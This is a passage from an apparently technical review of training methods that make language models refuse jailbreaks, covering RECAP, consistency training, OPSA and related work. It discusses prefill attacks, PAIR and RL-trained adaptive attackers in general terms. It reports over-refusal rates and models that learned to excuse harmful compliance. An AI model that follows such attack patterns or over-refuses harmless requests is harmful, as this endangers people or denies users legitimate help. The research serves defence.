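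The results count against the view that a model must write the bad openings itself. RECAP combines off-policy prefixes with on-policy continuations, and the source of the prefixes seems to matter little. When Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with prefixes of flawed reasoning from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from another family, the trained model scored 99.7% on the prefilled test. It scored the same with prefixes from a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model, and 80.2% with ordinary RL. In this respect, RECAP resembles the method that deliberately seeks out an informative state in Foster and colleagues' constructed task.

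It is still unclear whether the continuations need to be on-policy. A direct test would be SFT on stored recoveries from the same flawed reasoning, but the comparison doesn't include one. The closest substitute is Backtracking, a 2024 method that uses SFT and DPO to teach a model to reset and restart its answer. The Llama model scored 67.5% on the prefilled test with Backtracking and 79.2% with ordinary RL. But Backtracking also uses a different kind of recovery, a single explicit restart, so its lower score is weak evidence about stored data in general.

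Part of RECAP's advantage may also come from a steadier training signal. DAPO drops a prompt when all the answers to it score well, which will happen to many plain harmful requests once the model reliably refuses them. Flawed reasoning makes some answers fail again, which keeps those requests in training. The gain would still depend on reaching bad states, but other difficult harmful prompts might provide some of the same benefit.

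### Does RL generalise while SFT memorises?

Jia and colleagues expected RL to do better partly because of a broader claim about the two methods in a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* tested whether a model could apply what it had learned when the rules changed. In one task, the model combined four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

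After some initial SFT of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, further RL raised accuracy on the changed card game from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In the text version of the navigation task, RL raised per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, and SFT lowered it to 1.3%. During RL the model received its earlier attempts and a verifier's comments on them before trying again, and allowing more attempts improved generalisation. The RL runs therefore included practice at correcting errors, which is close to the remedy that the exposure-bias hypothesis implies. But the tasks did not involve refusal, and the tests used changed rules rather than an attacker searching for weaknesses.

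Later work suggests the training data explains much of the difference in generalisation between SFT and RL. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can generalise as well as RL, or better, when the training data is suitable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the dispute, describes similar findings, including one where SFT on reasoning with diverse prompts generalised better than RL.

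In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how the amount of training data affects comparisons of RL and SFT. They point out that in these comparisons RL usually trains on eight answers to each prompt, while SFT trains on one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the model's average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct answer per prompt scored lower. SFT came close to RL when it trained on as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000. It matched RL when the researchers also added about 98,000 incorrect answers, which brought the total up to RL's.

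The safety comparisons have the same imbalance. RL produced a stream of new answers in both Jia and colleagues' study and the RECAP experiments, and neither study reports an SFT baseline with as many answers. Some of RL's advantage over SFT could therefore disappear if SFT used more stored answers. However, the remedy only partly applies to refusal training. An incorrect solution in mathematics can still contain useful steps, whereas the failed samples in refusal training are harmful answers, and ordinary SFT on them would teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

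Hou and colleagues also found that, with one answer per prompt, SFT on answers from an RL-trained copy of the same model generalised better than SFT on answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. A mixture with 70% of its answers from the copy did best. This moderately supports training on text close to the model's own, even when that text is stored and strictly off-policy.

Training that improves a model's generalisation can also make it less safe. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, the models showed the weak generalisation that earlier studies had reported. After eight passes, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI also rose substantially in all three models tested, even though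 the training data was purely mathematical. It rose much less when the models trained on the same problems and solutions without the exploratory reasoning.

Before this training, the models often gave a short refusal. Afterwards they tended to begin with a warning, find a justification such as "for educational purposes", and then comply. Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training without the long reasoning and 6.3% in the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist through obstacles, and that they treated refusal as the obstacle when a request was harmful. RL on such a model would have many harmful samples to penalise, so Qi and colleagues' objection would be weak at the start of training. It would become stronger again as the model relearned to refuse early.

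## Consistency training with stored answers and with the model's own answers

*Consistency training* trains a model to answer a jailbroken version of a harmful request as it answers the plain version. If the model refuses the plain request, that refusal is already the behaviour developers want for the jailbroken one, so nobody has to write refusals or design a reward. Consistency training also allows a closer comparison of stored and self-written answers than comparing SFT with RL does, because the same frozen copy of the model can define the right behaviour in both cases.

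### Copying the model's own refusals

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested a supervised form of the method on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its name is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), because Chua and colleagues first devised it to stop irrelevant hints from biasing a model's answers. The starting model $\pi_0$ answers the plain request $x$, and SFT then raises the probability of that answer after the jailbroken version $\tilde{x}$:

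$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid \tilde{x}, y^*_{<t}), \qquad y^* \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$$

The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and disguised each one in several ways, such as through role play. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. Training on cases where the model complied with the plain request would have made it consistently unsafe.

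The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking mode off. The last two columns show the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Training | ClearHarm ASR | WildguardTest ASR | XSTest answered | Harmless WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| SFT on an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
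| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

BCT removed most of the vulnerability to these static attacks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues left out the harmless examples that developers usually mix in to prevent over-refusal, and they expect that adding them would help. The over-refusal estimates are rough because they come from 86 XSTest questions and 105 WildJailbreak requests.

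The stored answers may not need to come from the model in training. Training on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash (third row) gave less protection than BCT but also caused less over-refusal on both tests. The safety ranking was reversed for Gemma 3 4B, where SFT on answers from the older Gemma 2 cut the ClearHarm ASR from 88.8% to 3.9%, while BCT cut it only to 33.7%. However, training on a model's own answers preserved general knowledge slightly better, by 0.5 to 1.6 points on the MMLU exam questions.

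The DPO runs are relevant to exposure bias because the rejected answer in each pair was the starting model's own compliant answer to the jailbroken request, so training covered compliant prefixes from the model itself. DPO had a lower ASR than BCT on only three of the five models on each benchmark, usually with more over-refusal, so covering those prefixes gave no consistent advantage against static attacks.

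### Jailbroken prompts and compliant openings

BCT changes only the prompt, so the model still trains on an ideal refusal from the first word. Qi and colleagues' safety recovery examples keep the request plain but begin the answer with harmful text. Irpan and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that the model learns to switch to a refusal at a random point in its own compliant answer to a jailbroken request.

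Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried something close to this by treating a prefill as another kind of disguise. They had an "abliterated" Gemma model, one whose refusal behavior had been removed, write 23 harmful openings for each request in ClearHarm. They then used BCT to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-IT to continue from such openings with the refusal they would have given without one. After training, prefilling did not increase compliance in either model. As with Llama-2, stored openings from another model were enough to teach recovery, at least from openings of the same kind.

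BCT on jailbroken prompts alone had a much weaker effect. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, it lowered the extra compliance caused by prefilling from 52 to 34 percentage points. This may not be a gain in recovery, because a related method produced the same reduction by training the model only to resist misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, which had nothing to do with refusal. The measure is also the difference between compliance with and without the prefill, so it would fall if the model complied more often with requests without a prefill.

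### Grading the model's own answers

In Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, the model answers the jailbroken request itself. A frozen copy of the starting model acts as the teacher, reading the plain request followed by the student's answer. At each token of that answer, on-policy consistency training (OPCT) computes

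$$\delta_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})$$

and training lowers this difference. Averaged over the student's possible next tokens, $\delta_t$ is the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. OPCT is therefore on-policy distillation in which the teacher and student start as the same model and read different prompts.

Suppose the student begins an answer with "Sure" with probability 0.6 after the jailbroken request, while the teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 after the plain one. The difference in log probability is $\log 600$, or about 6.4, a heavy penalty. A few words later, after "Sure, here is", both models might give the next harmful word a probability of 0.9, because the teacher is also conditioned on the compliant opening and may be no more likely than the student to switch to a refusal. The difference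 is then zero, so that token provides no correction.

This limits what OPCT can teach about recovery. If the student came to match the teacher at every prefix, its recovery probability at a compliant prefix $w$ would be

$$r_{\text{student}}(\tilde{x}, w) = r_{\text{teacher}}(x, w)$$

Perfect training would undo the jailbreak's effect on recovery but would not raise recovery above the starting model's rate on plain requests, which for Llama-2-7B-Chat was at most about 43% after 40 harmful tokens. OPCT's strongest and most reliable signal is therefore likely to come at the start of the answer. A reasoning model may get more signal from later tokens if the teacher often corrects course after a bad start.

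### BCT and OPCT on the same requests

Han and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, the last two with reasoning switched on. They trained on 100 HarmBench requests and tested on another 100. Most of the jailbroken versions came from public collections of PAIR attacks, in which a language model disguises a request as a story or scenario. When an existing disguise failed, they generated new disguises, until more than 90% of the training requests had a version that worked on the undefended model. So at the start of training, the students would often have begun their responses by complying.

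The prompts and the teacher were the same for both methods, but the amount of training was not. The paper describes the number of answers per prompt as comparable, yet its list of settings gives one stored answer for BCT and eight sampled answers per training step for OPCT on the Qwen3 models (three on gpt-oss-20b). With about 100 prompts, the totals are roughly as follows:

| Model | BCT | OPCT |
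|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100 stored answers, 5 passes | 14,400 sampled answers |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 stored answers, 6 passes | 9,600 sampled answers |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100 stored answers, 9 passes | 1,500 sampled answers |

BCT also used a learning rate ten times as high as OPCT's. The three BCT runs took about 0.3 hours in total and the three OPCT runs about 16 hours. On the Qwen3 models, OPCT sampled at a temperature of 1.5. This makes compliant openings more frequent than in normal use, but it also means the samples are not strictly on-policy.

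Both methods nearly eliminated successful static attacks. Rounded to whole percentages, the ASR on the three models was 32%, 38% and 36% without training; 0%, 4% and 0% after BCT; and 0%, 0% and 1% after OPCT. The differences between BCT and OPCT are well within the margin of error.

The adaptive attacker was a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers trained with RL separately against each version of each target. They trained it on 15 of the 100 test requests and measured its success on 83 of the others. The attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts for each request, and a single success counted as a failure of the defence. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the threshold for success was 0.75.

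The undefended models failed on 94% to 100% of the requests. OPCT failed on 0%, 1% and 0%, in the same order of models as before. For BCT, the paper gives four accounts that do not agree:

| Part of the paper | BCT under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Defence succeeds on 87% on average |
| Introduction | Attacker succeeds on 87% |
| Results section | Attacker succeeds on about 12% and 4% (Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B), 5% on average over three models |
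| Appendix | Attacker succeeds on 16.9%, 12.0% and 0.0%, which averages 9.6% |

The 87% ASR in the introduction is probably the defence's success rate rather than the attack's, since it is far from every other figure. The disagreement between the results section and the appendix matters more. By the appendix figures, BCT fails on 14 of the 83 requests and OPCT on none with Qwen3-4B, while with Qwen3-8B BCT fails on ten and OPCT on one. If the results section's 4% is right, BCT fails on only about three requests with Qwen3-8B, and the difference from OPCT could easily be chance. OPCT does better on Qwen3-4B in both sections.

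Each of these figures comes from a single trained attacker. The confidence intervals in the appendix account for the choice of test requests but not for variation between attacker training runs. If the attacker trained against OPCT happened to learn poorly, OPCT would look more robust than it is.

### Over-refusal and lost abilities

Han and colleagues report that BCT caused much more over-refusal than OPCT on gpt-oss-20b, but they give no figures. They give scores for general abilities after jailbreak training, including scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

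| Model and training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| with BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| with OPCT | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| with BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| with OPCT | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| with BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| with OPCT | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

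BCT left gpt-oss-20b almost unusable. The trained model scored 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%, so it usually failed to give a usable answer. Its perfect record against the adaptive attacker is therefore no evidence of good refusal. OPCT did far less damage to this model, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 22 on MATH-500, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title.

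Training on stored answers does not always cause this much damage. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, also applied BCT to gpt-oss-20b with about 100 jailbreak pairs, but they added 100 harmless instructions, and the model's MMLU score stayed within a few points of the original. Han and colleagues used a different test, but a model that could hardly answer questions would have done badly on MMLU too. The collapse in their experiment may therefore have come from training repeatedly on a small set of refusals.

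### How much of the gap is due to on-policy sampling

Han and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that training on the model's own answers generalises better than training on a fixed one. The results are consistent with that, but OPCT also changes the loss and trains on far more answers. The number of different answers could matter a great deal by itself, as Hou and colleagues found in mathematics. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they make no comparison with DPO or RL from human feedback. A comparison with DPO would have been particularly useful, since it did about as well as BCT against Irpan and colleagues' static attacks.

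Two other experiments in the same paper make it less likely that the jailbreak result is an accident. One measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt a wrong answer the user suggested. On 6,000 test prompts, the average sycophancy rate across three models was 15.4% without training, 11.2% after SFT on stored answers and 8.1% after OPCT. This gap appeared without an adaptive attacker. In the jailbreak experiment, BCT and OPCT may have looked alike on static attacks because both were already close to zero.

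The other experiment trained models to mention safety hazards that a user had overlooked. SFT had three stored answers per prompt, while OPCT had only one sampled answer on two of the three models. OPCT still did better than SFT on two models and about as well on the third, so a larger supply of answers can't fully explain OPCT's results in this experiment. But on the two models with only one sampled answer, the learning rate for OPCT was ten times as high. A small comparison by Baseten (2026) on Qwen3-4B gives an early sign that on-policy samples and a dense training signal both matter.

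Robustness to an adaptive attacker does not require sampled answers, though. Shah and colleagues tested activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues had introduced alongside BCT. ACT trains the model's hidden states on the jailbroken prompt to match those on the plain request at the last few tokens before the answer. It uses no answers, stored or sampled. Against a similar RL-trained attacker, ACT held the ASR near zero on three of five reasoning models. It was generally more robust than BCT, but the two were about equal on gpt-oss-20b.

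Yet ACT had been much weaker than BCT on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it lowered the ClearHarm ASR only to 52.2%. The two papers' results may differ because of reasoning, since a model trained with BCT has to imitate hundreds of reasoning tokens, while ACT acts before the reasoning starts. The papers also used different attacks and training details.

### A lower attack success rate is not a measure of recovery

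The adaptive attack measures the combined effect of the chance of a compliant opening, $c$, and the recovery probability, $r$. Suppose the attacker's 40 attempts were independent and every request equally difficult. A 12% chance of at least one success would then mean a failure rate of about 0.32% per attempt. A model could have that rate with $r = 0.05$ and compliant openings in 0.34% of attempts, or with $r = 0.9$ and compliant openings in 3.2%. Either a lower $c$ or a higher $r$ could therefore explain OPCT's lower ASR.

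The gap suggests that BCT's protection depended more on the style of the training prompts, since an attacker that could search for new prompts found more that worked against it. OPCT may have taught the model to recognise harmful requests in a wider range of disguises, so compliant openings became rarer. It may also have taught the model to refuse after a compliant opening, but the way the teacher grades later tokens gives little reason to expect a large improvement there. Han and colleagues did not run a prefill test on the BCT and OPCT models, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

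Shah and colleagues ran a test of this kind on BCT and ACT. They took jailbroken prompts that the undefended model had complied with, inserted that model's compliant reasoning into the defended models, and had them write only the final answer. BCT models often followed the inserted reasoning and gave a harmful answer, while ACT models continued to refuse. The exposure-bias hypothesis predicts the BCT result for a model trained only on safe reasoning followed by refusals.

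The result for ACT is harder to explain with the hypothesis, because ACT never trains on compliant reasoning either. Shah and colleagues suggest that ACT settles the refusal in the model's hidden states before the reasoning begins, so later text has less influence on it. As evidence, they found a single direction in those states that controlled refusal. Shifting the undefended Qwen3-8B's hidden states along this direction made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and shifting the ACT model's the opposite way made it comply with most of them. The strongest shift toward refusal also caused refusals of about 21% of harmless requests, while moderate shifts caused almost none.

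## On-policy self-distillation in reasoning models

Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics, science and programming, which researchers call the *safety tax*. Two recent methods try to avoid this by training a reasoning model on its own safe answers. ThinkSafe collects the answers before training starts, while OPSA has the model write new ones throughout training. Comparing the two methods helps separate two meanings of "off-policy": text from another model, and text written before training begins.

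### Safe answers in the model's own words

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model can often recognise harm even when it complies with a harmful request. Before each harmful request, the method adds an instruction telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. A frozen copy of the model reasons and answers, and a guard model, Llama-Guard-3, removes unsafe responses. SFT then trains the model to give the remaining responses without the instruction. Harmless requests go through the same process with no instruction. All the requests come from the SafeChain dataset, but ThinkSafe discards the dataset's original answers, which a larger DeepSeek model wrote.

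A short calculation supports using the model's own text. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that an answer from the starting model $\pi_0$ passes the guard, and $\pi_0^+$ the model's distribution over only the answers that pass. For any distribution $q$ over passing answers,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log \alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0^+)$$

If 20% of the model's answers are judged safe, every safe target diverges from the model by at least 1.61, and the model's own safe answers achieve that minimum. Using another model's answers raises the divergence by the second term. The refusal instruction also raises it, because it changes which safe answers are likely. The paper therefore proves only that ThinkSafe stays closer to the original model if the instruction distorts the answers less than another teacher would.

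This argument is about preserving abilities, not missing prefixes. ThinkSafe's answers to harmful requests are meant to be safe throughout, so they should contain few compliant prefixes for the model to train on.

A comparison using two models of similar size supports the argument. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of average reasoning accuracy after training on safe answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, but 0.5 points after training on its own safe answers.

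### A teacher with orders to refuse

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that ThinkSafe removes only one of the two mismatches. The text is the model's own, but it doesn't change as the model does. In their method, OPSA, the student answers each request without any instruction. A frozen copy of the starting model reads an instruction $c$, the request and the student's answer so far, and supplies a target for every next token:

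$$L_{\text{OPSA}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}),\; \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $D$ is the average of forward and reverse KL. For harmful requests, $c$ allows only a brief refusal. For harmless requests, the teacher receives a different instruction, to help and not to refuse.

OPSA resembles OPCT, but its teacher may be better at recovery. A student that matched the OPSA teacher at every prefix would recover as often as the starting model does when instructed to refuse, rather than as often as it does on plain requests.

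### OPSA and ThinkSafe on the same requests

Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models on SafeChain's 40,000 requests, updating all the weights. They measured the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the rate of over-refusal on XSTest and WildBenign, the harmless part of WildJailbreak. The safety score is 100 minus the average of these five rates. The reasoning score averages two mathematics tests, GPQA and two programming tests. Each cell lists the results for the original model, ThinkSafe and OPSA, in that order.

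| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Safety score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66 / 19 / 15 | 2 / 15 / 6 | 59.8 / 82.7 / 88.2 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49 / 14 / 4 | 0 / 5 / 12 | 70.4 / 89.9 / 92.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 8 / 6 | 83.3 / 96.1 / 96.4 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73 / 42 / 32 | 1 / 14 / 6 | 55.8 / 69.2 / 78.1 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
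| R1-Distill-8B | 55 / 10 / 9 | 0 / 8 / 4 | 67.0 / 90.8 / 93.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

OPSA scored higher than ThinkSafe on both safety and reasoning on all five models. Its largest safety gains were 8.85 points on R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B. Only part of these gains came from fewer harmful answers. On Qwen3-0.6B, fewer harmful answers account for 2.2 of the 5.49 points and fewer refusals on WildBenign account for 3.4, while XSTest refusals rose slightly. On R1-Distill-1.5B, fewer harmful answers account for 5.8 of the 8.85 points. On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA reduced harm but more than doubled over-refusal.

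Averaged over the five models, the safety score was 74.5 after SFT on SafeChain's original answers, 85.7 after ThinkSafe and 89.7 after OPSA. Much of ThinkSafe's gain over SFT on the original answers probably comes from its refusal instruction, because Lee and colleagues found that training on the model's own text does little by itself. When they trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers, generated without the instruction and filtered for safety, the combined rate of harmful answers and over-refusal was 21.3%, compared with 19.6% before training and 4.5% with ThinkSafe.

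The second gain has several possible causes too. OPSA replaces single target tokens with whole distributions, drops the guard's filter, and prompts its teacher to help with harmless requests. That last change could explain much of the fall in over-refusal. The direction of KL seems to matter little, since safety scores on Qwen3-0.6B were between 88.2 and 88.8 with forward, reverse or averaged KL. The amount of training data doesn't explain the gain. When trained on a tenth of the requests, OPSA still beat ThinkSafe by 8.3 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 5.5 on R1-Distill-1.5B.

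OPSA's smaller safety tax may depend on how the weights are updated. In Fu and colleagues' reproduction of ThinkSafe, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 79.1% to 69.8%. In Lee and colleagues' original ThinkSafe experiments, accuracy hardly changed (72.5% to 72.4%). They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so on-policy training had little loss to prevent.

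*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-7B. OPSA again gave fewer harmful answers than ThinkSafe on average, by 4 to 23 percentage points. But it refused more harmless requests on all three models, and its reasoning score was slightly lower on two. OPSA's advantage in safety has therefore been more consistent than its advantages in over-refusal and reasoning.

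### Teacher flip rate

As with OPCT, a teacher that would also comply provides almost no correction, so OPSA works only if the instruction changes the teacher's response. To test instructions before training, Fu and colleagues defined the *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an instruction changes the frozen model's answer from unsafe to safe. They measured it for 30 instructions written by GPT-5.5, then trained models with three of them, using 96 harmful requests for each. Each cell gives the results for the weakest, middle and strongest instruction.

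| Model | Teacher flip rate | Harmful answers on HarmBench after training | Refusals on WildBenign after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11% / 71% / 78% | 73% / 11% / 5% | 0% / 25% / 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19% / 58% / 66% | 42% / 16% / 9% | 0% / 9% / 19% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9% / 35% / 54% | 76% / 40% / 35% | 4% / 17% / 17% |

The students ended up about as safe as their teachers. The original Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 83% of HarmBench requests. One instruction flipped 11% of requests to safe answers, so the teacher using it should still comply with about 72%. The trained student complied with 73%, so on-policy sampling achieved very little with this weak teacher. With the strongest instruction, the teacher should comply with about 6%, and the student complied with 5%.

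The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between flip rate and harmfulness, but each correlation uses only three instructions. It also states that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate, but in its own results, refusals on WildBenign were considerably higher for the other two instructions than for the weakest. The flip rates come from HarmBench, which is also one of the final tests, so the chosen instruction may suit that test especially well.

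### Token-level targets and single rewards

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with two on-policy methods on Qwen3-0.6B. One was GRPO, with a reward based on the guard model's score for each whole answer. The other was on-policy self-distillation, which works like OPSA but uses ThinkSafe's simpler instruction, gives no instruction for harmless requests, and uses reverse KL. The first column averages three rates of harmful answers and the refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better.

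| Training | Harm and over-refusal | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with KL targets on harmless requests | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |

GRPO and self-distillation both train on the student's own answers, so the 8-point difference between them should come mostly from the training signal. Fu and colleagues cite this result as evidence that token-level supervision works better than sparse rewards. But the signals also differ in content, since the teacher is explicitly instructed to refuse and GRPO uses only the guard's score.

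Liu and colleagues found no such advantage in safety. In their tests, GRPO was slightly safer than basic on-policy self-distillation on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and almost 10 points safer on R1-Distill-7B. Self-distillation refused fewer harmless requests and preserved reasoning better on all three models. Dense targets may therefore make training more precise without making the model safer overall.

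The same table gives a closer estimate of the value of on-policy sampling. ThinkSafe and the self-distillation baseline used the same instruction and starting model, and their results on harm and over-refusal differed by less than one point. The version of ThinkSafe in the last row, which uses only stored answers, did better than either. According to the paper's introduction, ThinkSafe is safer than on-policy distillation, but this is true only of the stored-answer version. Much of Fu and colleagues' larger gain on the same model may come from their stronger instruction and their separate instruction for harmless requests.

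On-policy sampling seemed to help in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Their self-distillation baseline was 1 to 5 points safer than ThinkSafe on all three models, although it trained on about 6,400 sampled answers, far fewer than ThinkSafe used. More training answers can't explain that difference, but the two methods also used different losses.

### Resistance to attacks

Fu and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on 159 HarmBench requests. They call all four adaptive, but only PAIR uses the target's replies to search for a better prompt. The others are a prefill test, 113 human-written jailbreak templates, and PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques. The table gives the average ASR per attempt for the original model, then ThinkSafe, then OPSA.

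| Model | Prefill test | Human templates | PAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2 / 5.7 / 2.3 | 42.5 / 12.8 / 9.9 | 17.9 / 5.0 / 6.1 | 49.5 / 25.8 / 33.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3 / 3.8 / 0.0 | 54.9 / 21.5 / 12.6 | 16.1 / 6.6 / 2.3 | 41.3 / 22.0 / 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 31.5 / 1.4 / 0.7 | 11.0 / 1.5 / 1.0 | 29.8 / 8.6 / 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2 / 14.3 / 3.6 | 50.0 / 26.1 / 31.5 | 20.0 / 9.6 / 9.6 | 48.8 / 34.8 / 25.8 |
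| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6 / 8.2 / 0.4 | 57.0 / 10.8 / 20.9 | 17.2 / 7.5 / 7.3 | 44.4 / 18.0 / 20.5 |

OPSA beat ThinkSafe on the prefill test for every model, as the exposure-bias hypothesis predicts. But ThinkSafe's training on fixed, safe answers had already removed most of the vulnerability on this test. Against PAIR, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. The averages also don't show how often a persistent attacker succeeds. After OPSA, at least one of 339 attempts with human templates worked on 61.6% of requests to Qwen3-8B and on more than 96% of requests to each of the other four models.

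The prefill test was mild. The model's reasoning began with one short, fixed sentence that expressed willingness to help but contained no harmful detail, and the model could still change course in the rest of its reasoning. A high score therefore gives little information about whether the model can recover after hundreds of harmful tokens.

### A better first decision or learned recovery

Fu and colleagues emphasise the first tokens in explaining OPSA's success. Across 500 answers from the original Qwen3-0.6B, they measured how far the instructed teacher's next-token distributions diverged from the student's. The divergence was highest within the first 10 tokens and had faded after about 30. It was especially large at words that typically open a compliant answer. OPSA reduced this divergence more than ThinkSafe did, which is unsurprising because OPSA trains directly to match the same teacher.

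If the correction comes mainly at the start, OPSA might work by lowering the chance of a compliant opening, $c$, without raising the recovery probability, $r$, by much. Llama-2's refusals showed the same shallow pattern. OPSA's prefill results don't rule out this explanation, because the fixed prefill sentence is short enough to end while the teacher's correction is still strong.

To measure how well the teacher itself recovers, Liu and colleagues had the student write the first part of an answer and the instructed teacher finish it, then counted how often the result was safe. This *teacher rescue rate* is the teacher's recovery probability averaged over the student's own prefixes, and it fell sharply as the prefixes grew longer. Early in training, it was below 75% for 256-token prefixes. By step 50, it was at least 75% even for 1,024-token prefixes. The teacher was frozen, so the improvement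 came from the student's safer prefixes.

Their method, EOPSA, therefore starts with short answers and allows longer ones once the rescue rate is high enough. To test this schedule, they also trained Qwen3-1.7B with several fixed limits on answer length. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that the model handled safely across four test sets.

| Maximum answer length in training | Handled safely |
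|---|---|
| No training | 54.4% |
| 32 tokens | 80.3% |
| 64 tokens | 83.3% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2% |
| 512 tokens | 85.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 82.8% |
| 4,096 tokens | 83.5% |
| Adaptive schedule | 86.1% |

Training on only the first 32 tokens produced about nine-tenths of the gain from training on answers of up to 4,096 tokens, so most of the benefit of on-policy self-distillation on these tests seems to come from better openings. Training on later tokens may add a few points. A model trained on only 32 tokens gets no training in recovering from a long compliant answer, and none of these tests began from a long harmful prefix, where that recovery would matter most.

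EOPSA also selects which tokens to train on, based on how the teacher's most likely token differs from the student's. In one category, explicit turns, the teacher favours a word such as "But" or "Wait" and the student does not. Training only on explicit turns raised the share of requests handled safely to 78.0%, compared with 89.3% for shifts from carrying out a task to checking the request, and 75.6% for punctuation and grammatical words. Explicit turns are the closest of these to recovery, yet they helped only slightly more than punctuation and grammatical words. However, they occurred only about once in every three answers, and a shift towards checking the request may also be a recovery if the model has already started to comply.

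Qwen3-1.7B handled 91.2% of requests safely when trained with the complete EOPSA method, compared with 88.7% with OPSA. EOPSA computed its loss on only about seven tokens per answer. Its students could also become safer than their frozen teachers, so a teacher's recovery probability does not strictly limit its student in practice. When Liu and colleagues replaced the teacher in basic self-distillation with the current student every 100 steps, the share of requests handled safely rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but the reasoning score fell from 60.5% to 55.4%.

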